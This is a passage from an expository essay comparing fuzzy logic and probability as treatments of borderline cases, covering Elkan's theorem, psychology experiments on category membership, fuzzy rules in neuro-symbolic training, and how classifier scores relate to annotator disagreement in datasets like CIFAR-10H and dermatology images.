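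Dubois and Prade had already published a more general result, which Elkan cites. No system can combine degrees between 0 and 1, a continuous rule that determines the degree of every compound from the degrees of its parts, and all the equivalences of classical logic. Fuzzy logic gives up some of the equivalences, and probability gives up the rule. Gaines arrives at the same choice by starting from a basic logic of uncertainty that both theories share, in which the values of "x and y" and "x or y" have the same sum as the values of x and y. This logic becomes probability if we add the principle that "x or not x" has value 1, or Łukasiewicz's fuzzy logic if we instead require the values of the parts to determine the value of the compound.

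Which of these to give up may depend on the case. De Silva and Attikiouzel imagine that John Doe's plane has crashed somewhere remote and that there is no news of survivors. Someone who gives "he is alive" a degree of 0.5 has to give 0.5 to "he is dead" and, by the minimum rule, to "he is both dead and alive", which is absurd. Dubois, Prade and Smets consider a man 1.75 metres tall, who may be tall to degree 0.5 and not tall to degree 0.5. They find it natural that he is somewhat both. John Doe is like the animal at dusk, and the man is like the wolfdog. Dubois, Prade and Smets themselves say that degrees of uncertainty can't follow rules like the minimum rule. The plane crash is a good reason not to use that rule for uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether the rule is wrong for the man's height.

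### Two clues about one melon

Elkan's other argument, about expert systems, doesn't depend on the theorem. Suppose a watermelon is by definition a melon that is red inside and green outside. For a particular melon, the evidence that it is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. The minimum rule gives "it is a watermelon" a strength of 0.5. Elkan thinks the strength should be higher, because being red inside and being green outside reinforce each other as signs of a watermelon.

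Dubois, Prade and Smets reply that probability wouldn't give a higher number either. If every watermelon must be red inside, a melon can't be more likely to be a watermelon than to be red inside. They are right about the example. Elkan has confused finding the strength of "A and B" with combining two pieces of evidence about a single statement.

His point holds for the second job. Suppose an animal at the edge of the field is equally likely to be a dog or a wolf, and we hear a bark and glimpse a collar. If each clue is four times as likely with a dog as with a wolf, either one alone makes the probability of a dog 0.8. If the clues are independent given the kind of animal, together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. If the second clue is instead the same bark picked up by another microphone, the probability stays at 0.8. A rule whose only inputs are the two values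 of 0.8 can't distinguish these cases. Chandrasekaran, who had built systems for medical diagnosis, reports that experts combined two findings differently depending on the disease and the purpose, so his group wrote the combinations into the system case by case.

Elkan also searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no report of a deployed expert system that used fuzzy logic as its main way of reasoning under uncertainty. He thought fuzzy controllers had succeeded because they are small, usually with fewer than 100 rules, and never feed the conclusion of one rule into another. Dubois, Prade and Smets name five expert systems with fuzzy rules that they say were in use, though these rely on more than the three simple rules. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, rejects the division between controllers and expert systems as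 unfounded. He adds that this doesn't justify using fuzzy logic, and that its supporters still need to explain why it suits vagueness or uncertainty.

### "Tall and not tall"

One could look for that account in how people talk. If ordinary speakers agree that a borderline man is "tall and not tall", that is some evidence for the fuzzy rules, because probability theory gives that description a probability of 0.

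Sam Alxatib and Jeffry Pelletier found in an experiment that people accept "tall and not tall" as a description of men of borderline height. David Ripley found similar agreement with contradictions about borderline cases.

These results are hard to explain if speakers treat "tall" as having a hidden cut-off, since no cut-off makes the sentence true. A defender of cut-offs would have to say that speakers move the cut-off between the two halves of the sentence. The minimum rule doesn't fully fit the results either, because it never gives "tall and not tall" a degree above 0.5 and so doesn't explain why someone would accept the sentence outright. Ripley and three colleagues later suggested that people apply a strict standard to "tall" when it stands alone and relax it when the sentence couldn't be true on a strict reading. This would explain why people accept the sentence, without appealing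 to degrees or probabilities.

Under the minimum rule, a sentence joined by "and" can't be truer than its least true part. In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith objected that a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than it is of a pet or of a fish. If being a good example is a matter of degree, and "pet fish" means "pet and fish", then under the minimum rule the guppy can't rank higher as a pet fish than as a pet. Probability has the same limit, so the example gives no reason to switch from the minimum rule to probability.

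A defender of fuzzy sets can say that the guppy is an odd *example* of a fish but is still entirely a fish. That seems right, and it means the guppy isn't a counterexample to the rule. But this defense doesn't work for a case that James Hampton reported in 1988, because that case is about whether something belongs to a category, not how typical it is. People tended to deny that chess is a sport but to accept it as a sport that is also a game. Perhaps the added words make them stretch the meaning of "sport" until the phrase fits, much as they may stretch "tall" to make sense of "tall and not tall". If so, people aren't combining two fixed numbers, and neither set of rules describes what they do.

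### Logical rules in neural training

Engineers face the same choice when they train a neural network to obey a logical rule. Training makes small changes to the network that improve some number, so the engineer has to turn the rule into a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the network's class scores. Logic Tensor Networks do this with fuzzy logic. They treat the network's outputs as truth values and compute the rule's truth value from them, as *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) explains. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes the main probabilistic alternatives, including the programming language DeepProbLog and a training penalty called the semantic loss. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the combinations of answers that satisfy the rule.

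When an engineer picks a formula for "and", even just for convenience, that choice determines whether the network can call something half dog and half wolf without penalty. Take the rule "no animal is both a dog and a wolf", and suppose the network gives a wolfdog a score of 0.5 for each. Łukasiewicz's "and" gives "dog and wolf" a degree of 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the rule is fully satisfied and training leaves the scores unchanged. With the minimum, the rule is satisfied only to degree 0.5. If we read the scores as independent probabilities, there is a 0.25 chance that the animal breaks the rule, the penalty is −log 0.75 = 0.29, and training keeps lowering the scores until at least one is close to 0.

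In practice, engineers mostly choose between fuzzy and probabilistic logic on other grounds. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) calls much of the use of fuzzy logic in this field relatively naive, since people usually treat it as a smooth version of true-or-false logic without considering vagueness. Another attraction of fuzzy logic is speed. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) notes that the number of possible worlds a probabilistic system has to consider grows very quickly as statements are added. Twenty yes-or-no statements already have more than a million combinations, whereas a fuzzy system evaluates the formula only once.

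Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026) compared the options directly in *Time to Reason*. They trained a network on sequences of pictures of handwritten digits or clothes. They labelled each sequence by whether it obeyed a rule about order, such as "if a 0 appears, a 1 must follow later", but did not label the individual pictures, so the network had to learn the categories from the sequence labels alone. The table gives the percentage of individual pictures it then classified correctly, averaged over four set-ups with ten runs each.

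| Rule for "and" | 2 categories | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 99.9 | 97.7 | 93.3 | 89.2 |
| Minimum | 99.9 | 62.2 | 32.1 | 19.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9 | 64.0 | 49.2 | 37.6 |

With eight categories, the network trained with the minimum classified single pictures only slightly better than guessing, which would get 12.5% right, but it still judged 86% of whole sequences correctly.

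Andreoni and colleagues explain the gap by how much the network can learn from a mistake under each rule. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, so a sequence of ten pictures corrects the network's score for just one of them. Łukasiewicz's "and" over n scores stays at 0 unless their average is above (n − 1)/n. For five scores, the average must be above 0.8, which is true of only one in 120 of the possible combinations, and a network that has barely begun to learn seldom reaches it. Multiplication provides some correction for nearly every picture, but *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that one score close to 0 almost eliminates the correction to the others.

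Multiplication compared well with NeSyA, a system that treats the scores as probabilities. With eight categories, NeSyA classified about 88% of the pictures correctly on average, and its logical part took 100 to 150 times as long. These results don't favour degrees of membership over probabilities, though. Every picture in the test shows exactly one digit or garment, so there are no borderline cases. Multiplication, the fuzzy rule that performed best, is also the one that gives correct probabilities for independent statements, so it seems to have succeeded as a faster substitute for probabilistic calculation.

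Multiplication only approximates probability. *LTLZinc* (2025) says that it overestimates probabilities when statements aren't independent, because of how it handles "or". Its rule for "or" adds the two values and subtracts their product, so if "dog" has probability 0.5, "it is a dog or it is a dog" gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75 instead of 0.5. The rule can also underestimate. If "dog" and "wolf" each have probability 0.5 and exclude each other, "dog or wolf" is certain, but the rule again gives 0.75.

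Systems that do use probabilities often reintroduce this problem by assuming that their scores are independent. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) prove that such a system can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts. Suppose the system knows that the animal at dusk is either a dog or a wolf but can't tell which. It should give 0.5 to each and 0 to "both" and to "neither". With independent scores of 0.5, it gives "both" and "neither" 0.25 each. It can completely satisfy the rule that exactly one label applies only by setting one score to 1 and the other to 0. This resembles Elkan's theorem because the scores of the parts again determine the score of the whole, which leaves no usable values between 0 and 1.

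## What people do with borderline cases

A classifier learns its categories from labels that people wrote. If those people labelled a photograph of a wolfdog the same way as a photograph of a dim outline that might be a dog, a program can't learn from their labels to separate the two cases. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s whether people distinguish partial membership in a category from doubt about membership.

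### Thirty students and 540 questions

Much of the later research starts from an experiment in *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978). Thirty college students were given 540 pairs of a thing and a category, such as apple and fruit, and asked whether the thing belonged to the category. They answered the same questions again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each thing was of its category.

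The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers in both sessions. They disagreed about things of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their minds about them. Verheyen, White and Égré's *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* reports that overall, 17% of the answers went against the majority and 12% changed between the sessions. When James Hampton and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2006 with other students, the figures were 19% and 10%. These averages include many easy cases. In the 2006 experiment, about 35% of the answers about things of middling typicality went against the majority; an even split would be 50%.

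The two rates are also evidence of where the disagreement comes from. Suppose that 60% of students say chess is a sport because every student is equally undecided and says "yes" with probability 0.6. Then 40% of the answers go against the majority, and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the students change their answer the next time. If all students are alike, changes must be at least as common as minority answers, whatever the probability is. But changes were less common, at 12% against 17%. Unless the students remembered their earlier answers, which seems unlikely after a month and 540 questions, some of them must have had lasting differences of opinion. Some must also have been undecided, since nobody with a firm opinion would have changed an answer. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, likewise concludes that the answers reflect a mixture of lasting differences and indecision.

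### Cups that turn into bowls

In an experiment published in 1973, the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cup-like objects with different proportions and asked them to name each one. As the objects got wider, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl", but there was no width at which everyone switched. Some people called tall, straight-sided objects "mugs". People who imagined the object full of mashed potato switched to "bowl" at a narrower width than people who imagined it full of coffee.

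Labov turned his results into a formula. People regularly call a round container a cup if the ratio of its depth to its width differs from 1 by no more than

r = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

Each α stands for a cup-like feature, such as having a handle or being used for hot drinks. It is a positive number if the container has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a handle adds 0.2 and use for hot drinks adds 0.3. A container with both can have any ratio from 0.5 to 1.5 and still be a cup, but without the handle the range shrinks to 0.7 to 1.3. Beyond the range, the probability that someone says "cup" falls in a straight line to 0.

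His numbers are probabilities of using a word, so they fit the view that degrees of membership are really facts about speakers. They don't measure whether someone who hesitates over a wide cup thinks it is partly a cup.

### A cut-off that moves

Hampton's threshold model explains how a simple rule can produce gradual changes like those Labov found. A person's concept of a bird contains attributes such as feathers, wings and flying, some of which count for more than others. The person compares an animal with these attributes and calls it a bird if the overall similarity reaches a cut-off.

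If nothing else happened, she would always give the same answer about the same animal. But people place the cut-off differently, and one person may place it differently from day to day. Her sense of the similarity may vary as well. If this variation follows a bell curve, the probability of a "yes" is

P(yes) = Φ((similarity − average cut-off) / spread)

This formula is the same as the one for the unknown cut-off for "dog", except that it uses similarity instead of ancestry. Hampton's cut-off, unlike Williamson's, is only where a particular person draws the line on a particular occasion.

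Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, tested the model on McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, using 482 things in 17 categories. He used the typicality ratings, adjusted for differences between the categories, as a measure of similarity. The curve he fitted predicts an even split at a rating of about 5.1 and has a spread of about 1.75 points. It predicts that 26% of people will say "yes" to a thing rated 4, about 70% to one rated 6 and 95% to one rated 8. The curve accounts for about 86% of the variation in how often people said "yes". With the easy cases excluded, leaving the 324 things that got between 5% and 95% "yes" answers, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was still 0.85.

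People classified whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality ratings predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. They seem to pay less attention to appearance when deciding what something is than when rating how typical it is.

Hampton then asked 20 volunteers to sort the same things again, with two extra answers, "only technically speaking a member" and "technically speaking not a member". Volunteers who knew the biology should have agreed on which answer to give. But for tadpoles, sharks, lampreys, stingrays and seahorses, some said the animal was only technically a fish and others said it was technically not one. Hampton suggests that they may have used these answers to mark a borderline case, or may have believed there was a technical definition but not known it well enough to apply it. The second explanation is ordinary uncertainty, so some of the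 apparent fuzziness of "fish" may come from people not knowing whether a seahorse is one.

### An untypical bird is still a bird

A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but hardly anyone would say it is only partly a bird. *Typicality* is how well something represents a category, and degree of membership is the extent to which it belongs. A Labrador is probably a more typical dog than a hairless Chihuahua, but both are dogs to degree 1. If we used typicality ratings as degrees of membership, we would treat every unusual breed as a borderline case.

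Osherson and Smith argued in 1997 that typicality and degree of membership must have different psychological sources, because typicality can vary among things that all fully belong to a category. Hampton replies that similarity can produce both. Membership can reach its maximum of 1 and stay there while similarity and typicality keep rising, just as the notes at the right-hand end of a piano are all clearly high, although each is higher than the last.

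In the bell-curve version of Hampton's model, the curve never reaches 0 or 1, so nothing is completely in or out of a category. A mountain, for example, would be furniture to some tiny degree, because both are physical objects. Hampton therefore prefers a curve that does reach 0 and 1. It has the same shape as Zadeh's curve for "young", but rises instead of falling.

### Why changed answers don't settle the question

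McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets. Fuzzy categories would produce the results they found, but other explanations predict the same results.

Suppose we show a wolfdog to a breeder twice and allow her only "dog" or "not a dog". If she thinks it is exactly half a dog, neither answer is better, and she may well choose differently the second time. If she has a sharp cut-off that moves, she will change her answer whenever the cut-off moves past the animal. If she believes there is a correct answer but doesn't know it, she will guess. In all three cases, she could say "dog" half the time and change her answer half the time.

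Verheyen and colleagues found another reason people change their answers. They asked 60 students at KU Leuven in Belgium whether an item belonged to a category, for 132 mostly borderline pairs, and repeated the questions a month later. For fish, sports and tools, about 16% of the answers changed. The researchers then used a statistical model to separate differences in people's cut-offs, such as how much they demand of a sport, from differences in what they look for. For example, someone who thinks a sport needs competition will include chess, but someone who thinks it needs physical effort won't.

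The model put each student in one of two groups according to what they seemed to look for. Of the 59 students who changed at least one answer about sports, 14 moved to the other group in the second session. For tools, 17 of 60 moved, and for fish, 9 of 53. So a person may classify a wolfdog by its ancestry one month and by its behaviour the next, and a single moving cut-off doesn't describe that change.

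Hampton's 2006 experiment tested whether people classify more consistently when they know what the classification is for. Some students were given a purpose, such as sorting animals for an environmental agency or for an online discussion group about fish. With a technical purpose, 18.0% of answers went against the majority, compared with 17.1% with an everyday purpose and 18.6% with none. These differences were too small to count as evidence of an effect, so missing context doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement.

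Hampton, Estes and Simmons asked people to judge two colours between blue and purple at the same time. If the answers were independent, people should sometimes have called the bluer colour purple and the more purple one blue. Hampton reports that they did this only 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials. This fits a cut-off that stays fixed while someone judges both colours. It also fits degrees of membership, because a person who thinks in degrees can see which colour is bluer. In an unpublished study, Hampton found that answers about two borderline items were more or less independent for categories such as fruit, which don't vary along a single scale.

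People also leave a gap when they are merely uncertain. In experiments that Bonini and colleagues published in 1999, the shortest height that people called "tall" was greater than the tallest height they called "not tall". But people left a similar gap for "above average height", which has an exact cutoff that they don't know. A gap therefore doesn't prove that people believe in partial membership. Hampton thinks it is also weak evidence for Williamson's view that vagueness is ignorance, because judgements about vague categories differ in many other ways from judgements about unknown facts.

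### Asking about degree and confidence separately

Researchers can test what people mean by "partly" more directly by letting them give that answer and then asking how sure they are. If "partly furniture" just means "I don't know whether it's furniture", people should be less confident about the kinds of category that get more "partly" answers.

Psychologists have compared natural categories with artefacts, the things people make. In *Domain differences in absolute judgments of category membership*, Gil Diesendruck and Susan Gelman asked 42 adults about the typicality or membership of 293 animals and artefacts. People gave more all-or-nothing answers about membership than about typicality for animals, but not for artefacts. This difference remained at almost every level of typicality, so it wasn't just that the animals on the list were better examples.

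The psychologist Zachary Estes tested whether doubt could explain this difference. In his first experiment, 20 students rated from 0 to 10 how far each thing belonged to its category and how confident they were. The borderline cases included a refrigerator as furniture and an avocado as fruit. A confidence of 5 could mean that a student was unsure about membership or unsure about having picked exactly the right number on the scale. So in the second experiment, Estes gave 39 students only three choices, "nonmember", "partial member" and "full member". He also used new borderline cases, and the natural ones included a coyote, a hyena and a wolf as dogs.

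| Borderline cases | Artefacts | Natural categories |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: answers between the ends of the scale | 56% | 34% |
| Experiment 1: average confidence | 8.77 | 7.50 |
| Experiment 2: "partial member" answers | 53% | 34% |
| Experiment 2: average confidence | 7.68 | 7.20 |

In both experiments, people gave more partial answers about artefacts and were also more confident about them. If partial answers only expressed doubt, we would expect people to be less confident about artefacts. People might feel confident answering "partly" because it is a safe choice, but that doesn't explain why they choose it more often for artefacts, since it is just as safe for an avocado as for a refrigerator.

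Doubt seems to explain some of the partial answers. Among both the artefacts and the natural categories, people were less confident about the things that got more partial answers. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to −0.64, so confidence accounts for 15% to 41% of the variation between borderline things. Doubt may not be the cause, though, because a thing that really does belong only in part may also be harder to judge.

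Confidence ratings, too, can reflect partial membership as well as ignorance. Verheyen and colleagues cite Koriat and Sorka (2015) as finding that people are less confident about borderline cases. A breeder who has the wolfdog's papers might report low confidence in "dog" because she dislikes having to choose between "dog" and "not a dog", but she might be quite sure if she could say "half". If participants must answer yes or no and then rate their confidence, an experiment can therefore record partial membership as doubt. A membership scale can lead to the opposite error.

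In a 2004 study, Hampton let people answer "intermediate" for borderline cases and then asked them why. They could say that they didn't know enough about the thing or the category, that the word was ambiguous, or that it was unclear whether the category had a broad or a narrow sense. The answers divided evenly among these three reasons, and people mostly cited a lack of knowledge for biological categories such as birds and fruit. So about two-thirds of the time, people attributed the difficulty to the word rather than to their own knowledge. This is evidence against treating every intermediate answer as doubt. It's weaker evidence for degrees of membership, because a word with a broad and a narrow sense could have a sharp boundary in each.

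### Fact or opinion

Estes argues that people are highly confident about artefacts because they regard such questions as matters of opinion. Someone who thinks a refrigerator is partly furniture has little reason to hesitate, because no expert can prove her wrong. But she may believe that a biologist could tell her whether a seahorse is a fish, in which case her own answer could be mistaken.

Verges (2005) found that people who saw category membership as more subjective also gave more graded answers. She then tried to change how subjective the question seemed, but could not establish that this changed the answers, so the correlation may not be causal.

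The contrast between animals and artefacts isn't entirely reliable. In 1995, the psychologist Charles Kalish compared ten artefacts with ten natural things and found no difference in graded answers, though he later pointed out that the choice of things to ask about can greatly affect the result. He also asked people directly whether membership was a matter of fact or of opinion. Hampton reports that this study gave no clear sign that people thought either kind of category followed strict rules.

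People don't always classify an animal by its ancestry. Hampton described an animal that was born to two zebras but, after eating a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of the people he asked said it was really a zebra. Some of the others may have thought the diet could change the animal's species, but the remaining answers suggest that appearance and behaviour count even when people know an animal's parents.

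It is hard to predict how people would label a wolfdog seen in full daylight. Some would confidently call it half a dog. Others would assume that zoology has a definite answer and say they don't know it, even with the breeder's papers in front of them. People can distinguish partial membership from doubt when given the chance, but one person may report partial membership and another doubt about the same animal.

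Hampton suggests that when people judge how far something belongs to a category, they may be judging how comfortable they would feel using the word, which depends on how many other speakers would accept it. If he is right, a person who confidently answers "it's half a dog" may be estimating what other people would say, not reporting a separate quantity in the animal. That person can still distinguish this answer from "I can't see what it is."

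## What a trained classifier's score means

People who label training photographs can tell "it's half a dog" from "I can't see what it is", but they seldom get to record the difference. They usually choose one category per photograph, and the classifier learns from those choices.

### Why scores follow the frequency of labels

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train to lower a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. For one photograph with one label, the penalty is

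loss = −log(score for that label)

If the label is "dog", the loss is 0 when the score for "dog" is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Suppose a share p of the annotators, the people who write the labels, call a photograph "dog" and the rest call it "wolf". If the network gives "dog" a score of q and "wolf" a score of 1 − q, its average loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

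The slope of this curve is

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q)

which is negative when q is below p, zero when q equals p and positive when q is above p. The average loss is therefore smallest when the score equals the share of annotators who chose the label.

| Score for "dog" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss if 50 of 100 annotators say "dog" | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.77 | 2.31 |
| Average loss if 97 of 100 say "dog" | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

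The same result holds for any number of categories. With label frequencies p and scores q, the average loss splits into two sums over the categories:

−sum of p log q = −sum of p log p + sum of p log(p/q)

The first sum on the right depends only on the annotators. The second can't be negative, because log u is never greater than u − 1, so the sum of p log(q/p) is at most the sum of q − p, which is 0. The second sum is 0 only when q equals p for every category. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, arrive at the same loss by asking how to train a classifier to predict the labels people will give new pictures.

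A score is therefore, at best, the chance that an annotator picks that label, and networks' scores often differ from that chance. A network trained many times on the same photograph with the same label can memorise it and give the label a score near 1. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that accurate modern networks are systematically overconfident.

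Even a perfectly trained classifier's score can differ from the chance that the label is correct. Suppose that 80% of the animals behind a dim outline are dogs, but annotators don't know this and half of them guess "wolf". A network trained on their guesses will learn a score of 0.5 for "dog", while one trained on what people found when they crossed the field would learn 0.8. The wolfdog has no second score like this, because crossing the field wouldn't produce a better label.

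### A hundred annotators, two photographs

Suppose 100 annotators label each of our two photographs. Fifty call the wolfdog a dog because they think it is more dog than wolf, or because they have to choose a label. Fifty guess "dog" for the animal at dusk. The training target for "dog" is 0.5 in both cases, so the same score minimizes the loss for both photographs.

The network receives the photographs as well as the labels, and one photograph is much darker than the other. Its internal calculations may well represent that difference, but the loss doesn't make the score reflect it, because moving either photograph's score away from 0.5 would raise the loss.

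To repeat the complete-knowledge test with votes, suppose the annotators also see a second photograph of each animal, taken in good light. For the animal photographed at dusk, 97 now say "dog" and 3 say "wolf", perhaps by mistake. For the wolfdog, the split stays near 50 to 50.

Training the network on the dusk photographs with labels from the clear ones might not solve the problem. If half of the animals with that outline were wolves, the labels from their clear photographs would split 3 to 97, while those for the other half would split 97 to 3. The average of 0.03 and 0.97 is 0.5, so the network would still learn 0.5 for the outline, just as it does for wolfdogs.

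Pairs of labels can distinguish uncertainty from fuzziness. If an animal is photographed at dusk as an outline and later photographed clearly, two people who independently label the clear photograph agree with probability 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.94. Two people who label a wolfdog agree only half the time. A second output trained to predict this agreement from the first photograph would learn 0.94 for the outline and 0.5 for the wolfdog. Ordinary training takes labels one at a time, so it never uses this information. The method requires clear photographs of the same animals, which most datasets don't have.

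### Half a million labels for small pictures

Peterson and his colleagues built CIFAR-10H, a well-known dataset with many labels per picture. It covers the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as dog, cat and truck. They recruited 2,571 people online, and each sorted 200 pictures. After removing 14 people who failed checks with obvious pictures, they had 511,400 labels, about 51 per picture.

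CIFAR-10H uses images from CIFAR-10, which its creators chose partly because the images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and this low resolution makes people disagree. They also wanted examples near the boundaries of categories, which more carefully selected datasets tend to leave out. CIFAR-10H therefore contains both kinds of difficulty, and an even split between "cat" and "dog" doesn't show which kind caused it.

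The shares of annotators who chose each category can serve as a soft label, a training label that spreads its weight over several categories. Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs, once on soft labels and once on the official single labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 pictures outside the training set. On pictures less like the training set, such as zebras that counted as horses, they raised it from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when they were wrong.

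One of their comparisons fits the derivation closely. They further trained an already trained network on different kinds of label and measured its cross-entropy against the human labels, where lower is better. For a network design called VGG, the cross-entropy was 0.54 with the official labels, 0.34 with soft labels, and 0.35 with single labels drawn at random in proportion to the votes. Randomly drawn labels have the same frequencies as the votes, so the network should learn nearly the same scores from them as from soft labels. Soft labels averaged over each category instead of matched to each picture gave 0.42, so information about *which* pictures people disagree about also improves the result.

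### Calibration when people disagree

A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right. Of the pictures whose top category scores 0.8, 80% should belong to that category. This assumes that every picture has one correct label. Researchers often choose that label by majority vote, so a picture that gets 51 votes out of 100 for "dog" has a target of 1 for "dog".

Tao and colleagues use an artificial example to show that a standard correction fitted to majority labels can make a classifier's scores worse estimates of what people would say. The example has three groups of points. In the middle group, 70% of the labels name one category and 30% another, so the majority label is the same for every point in that group. After the correction, the average gap between score and accuracy fell from 3.25 to 1.11 percentage points when they measured accuracy against the majority labels,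 but rose from 6.26 to 9.64 when they measured it against labels drawn at random from the annotators.

Temperature scaling corrects a network's scores by dividing its raw outputs by a single number before turning them into scores. A larger number makes the scores less extreme. For one network on CIFAR-10H, the best number was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with all the labels. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" are the only categories, and the raw output for "dog" is 4 points higher. The uncorrected score for "dog" is 0.98. Dividing the raw outputs by 2.03 lowers it to 0.88, and dividing them by 3.18 lowers it to 0.78. If annotators were evenly split on this picture, 0.78 would still be too high, because temperature scaling uses the same number for every picture.

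Tao and colleagues also used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, saying whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the average gap between score and accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct label is drawn at random from the annotators' labels.

| Labels used to fit the correction | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
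| No correction | 4.97 | 27.79 |
| Majority label | 4.29 | 10.55 |
| One random label per item | 1.45 | 2.82 |
| All labels | 1.51 | 3.22 |

One random label per item works about as well as all of them, as the derivation predicts. Researchers can therefore correct the scores without 50 labels per picture, as long as they keep some individual labels instead of replacing them with the majority's choice.

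People disagree about a CIFAR-10H picture largely because it shows so little, whereas people who disagree about a pair of sentences in ChaosNLI have all the words and usually interpret them differently. Tao and colleagues call the disagreement in both datasets irreducible aleatoric uncertainty, and the same correction improves the scores for both. After the correction, a score of 0.5 is a better estimate of how people would vote, but it is no easier to tell whether they can't see the wolfdog or can't decide what to call it.

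Some researchers object to measuring calibration when annotators disagree, because there is no correct label to compare with. Tao and colleagues keep the measure because a user who relies on a score may later encounter the opinion of one randomly chosen expert. That seems reasonable for the wolfdog, because there is only opinion to predict. For the animal at dusk, a user probably wants to know what the animal is, so good calibration against other people's guesses is much less useful.

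### Dermatologists who disagree

Medical photographs raise the same problem with more at stake. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied a classifier that chooses among 419 skin conditions from three photographs of a patient. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought possible in each case. For one photograph, two of the six dermatologists put hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, first. One named only melanoma, a dangerous cancer. A fourth listed both, plus a skin tag, without ranking them, and the other two put different conditions first.

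To measure how firmly such rankings support a diagnosis, Stutz and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for unreliable annotators. They drew many possible sets of probabilities for the conditions and counted how often the same condition was the most probable. In at least a quarter of the cases, that percentage was well below 100%. They also point out that adding annotators would bring the percentage closer to 100% without making the case any clearer. With a million annotators, we would know almost exactly what share of people call the wolfdog a dog, but that share might still be about half.

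Their classifiers learned from soft labels made from the rankings. A first place counts as 1, a second place as 1/2, a third place as 1/3, and so on, and the totals are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose 100 annotators all rank "dog" first and "wolf" second for a wolfdog. The soft label is 0.67 for "dog" and 0.33 for "wolf", although all of them would pick "dog". By the derivation, the network learns these targets, so its score of 0.67 for "dog" isn't the probability that an annotator would pick "dog". The meaning of a score depends on the method used to turn people's answers into labels.

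Stutz and colleagues discussed some of the most disputed cases with two dermatologists, who mostly blamed missing information or inconclusive pictures. Only a few disagreements seemed to come from careless or inexperienced annotators. This suggests that most of the disputed skin photographs were disputed because annotators lacked information rather than because the conditions have fuzzy boundaries, although the exercise was informal. The dermatologists may also have assumed that each patient had one definite condition, and so didn't look for borderline cases.

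Examining a skin sample under a microscope doesn't always settle a diagnosis. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) reports that specialists agree only moderately even with this examination, which doctors treat as the best available standard. They may disagree because some conditions have no sharp boundary between them, or because some specialists are more skilled than others.

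The paper also argues that single labels make a test unfair to classifiers that report realistic uncertainty. Suppose 51 of 100 experts call a lesion malignant and the test counts only "malignant" as correct. A classifier that gives "malignant" a score of 0.51 has a loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 0.95 has a loss of 0.05. The second looks far better, although the first one's score matches the share of experts who called the lesion malignant.

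Disagreement can also come from one annotator's habits. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024), four dermatologists examined 204 images for visual signs of a common skin cancer. Pairs drawn from the first three almost agreed on 74% to 78% of the images, but pairs that included the fourth did so on only 47% to 52%. A soft label from this panel partly reflects how the fourth dermatologist works and would change if someone else took that place.

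Researchers who lack expert opinions on individual photographs sometimes simulate them. For one collection of about 25,000 skin images, Tao and colleagues generated nine artificial opinions per image from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another. They used the same probabilities for any two images of the same condition, even if one was sharp and the other blurred. Such labels are adequate for testing a calibration method, but they can't help a classifier distinguish a borderline lesion from a poor photograph.

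### "Both", "neither" and scores that add up to 1

Most classifiers that choose among several categories turn their raw outputs into scores with a formula called softmax. If z is the raw output for a category, then

score = exp(z) / sum of exp(z) over all categories

Softmax scores always add up to 1. If the only categories are "dog" and "wolf", the scores can't both be 1 or both be 0. An animal with strong signs of both might get raw outputs of 3 and 3, and a tractor might get −3 and −3. Softmax gives 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, because adding the same amount to every raw output doesn't change the scores.

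These scores rest on two assumptions that Merten and colleagues found behind probability models: exactly one category applies, and the list of categories is complete. The second assumption failed in their own project. In the fifteenth century, legal texts in Middle Low German began to use a new construction for stating punishments, as in "on the penalty of one mark". None of the existing labels fitted it, so the annotators needed a new one. A classifier with a fixed list would have had to divide its score among the old labels.

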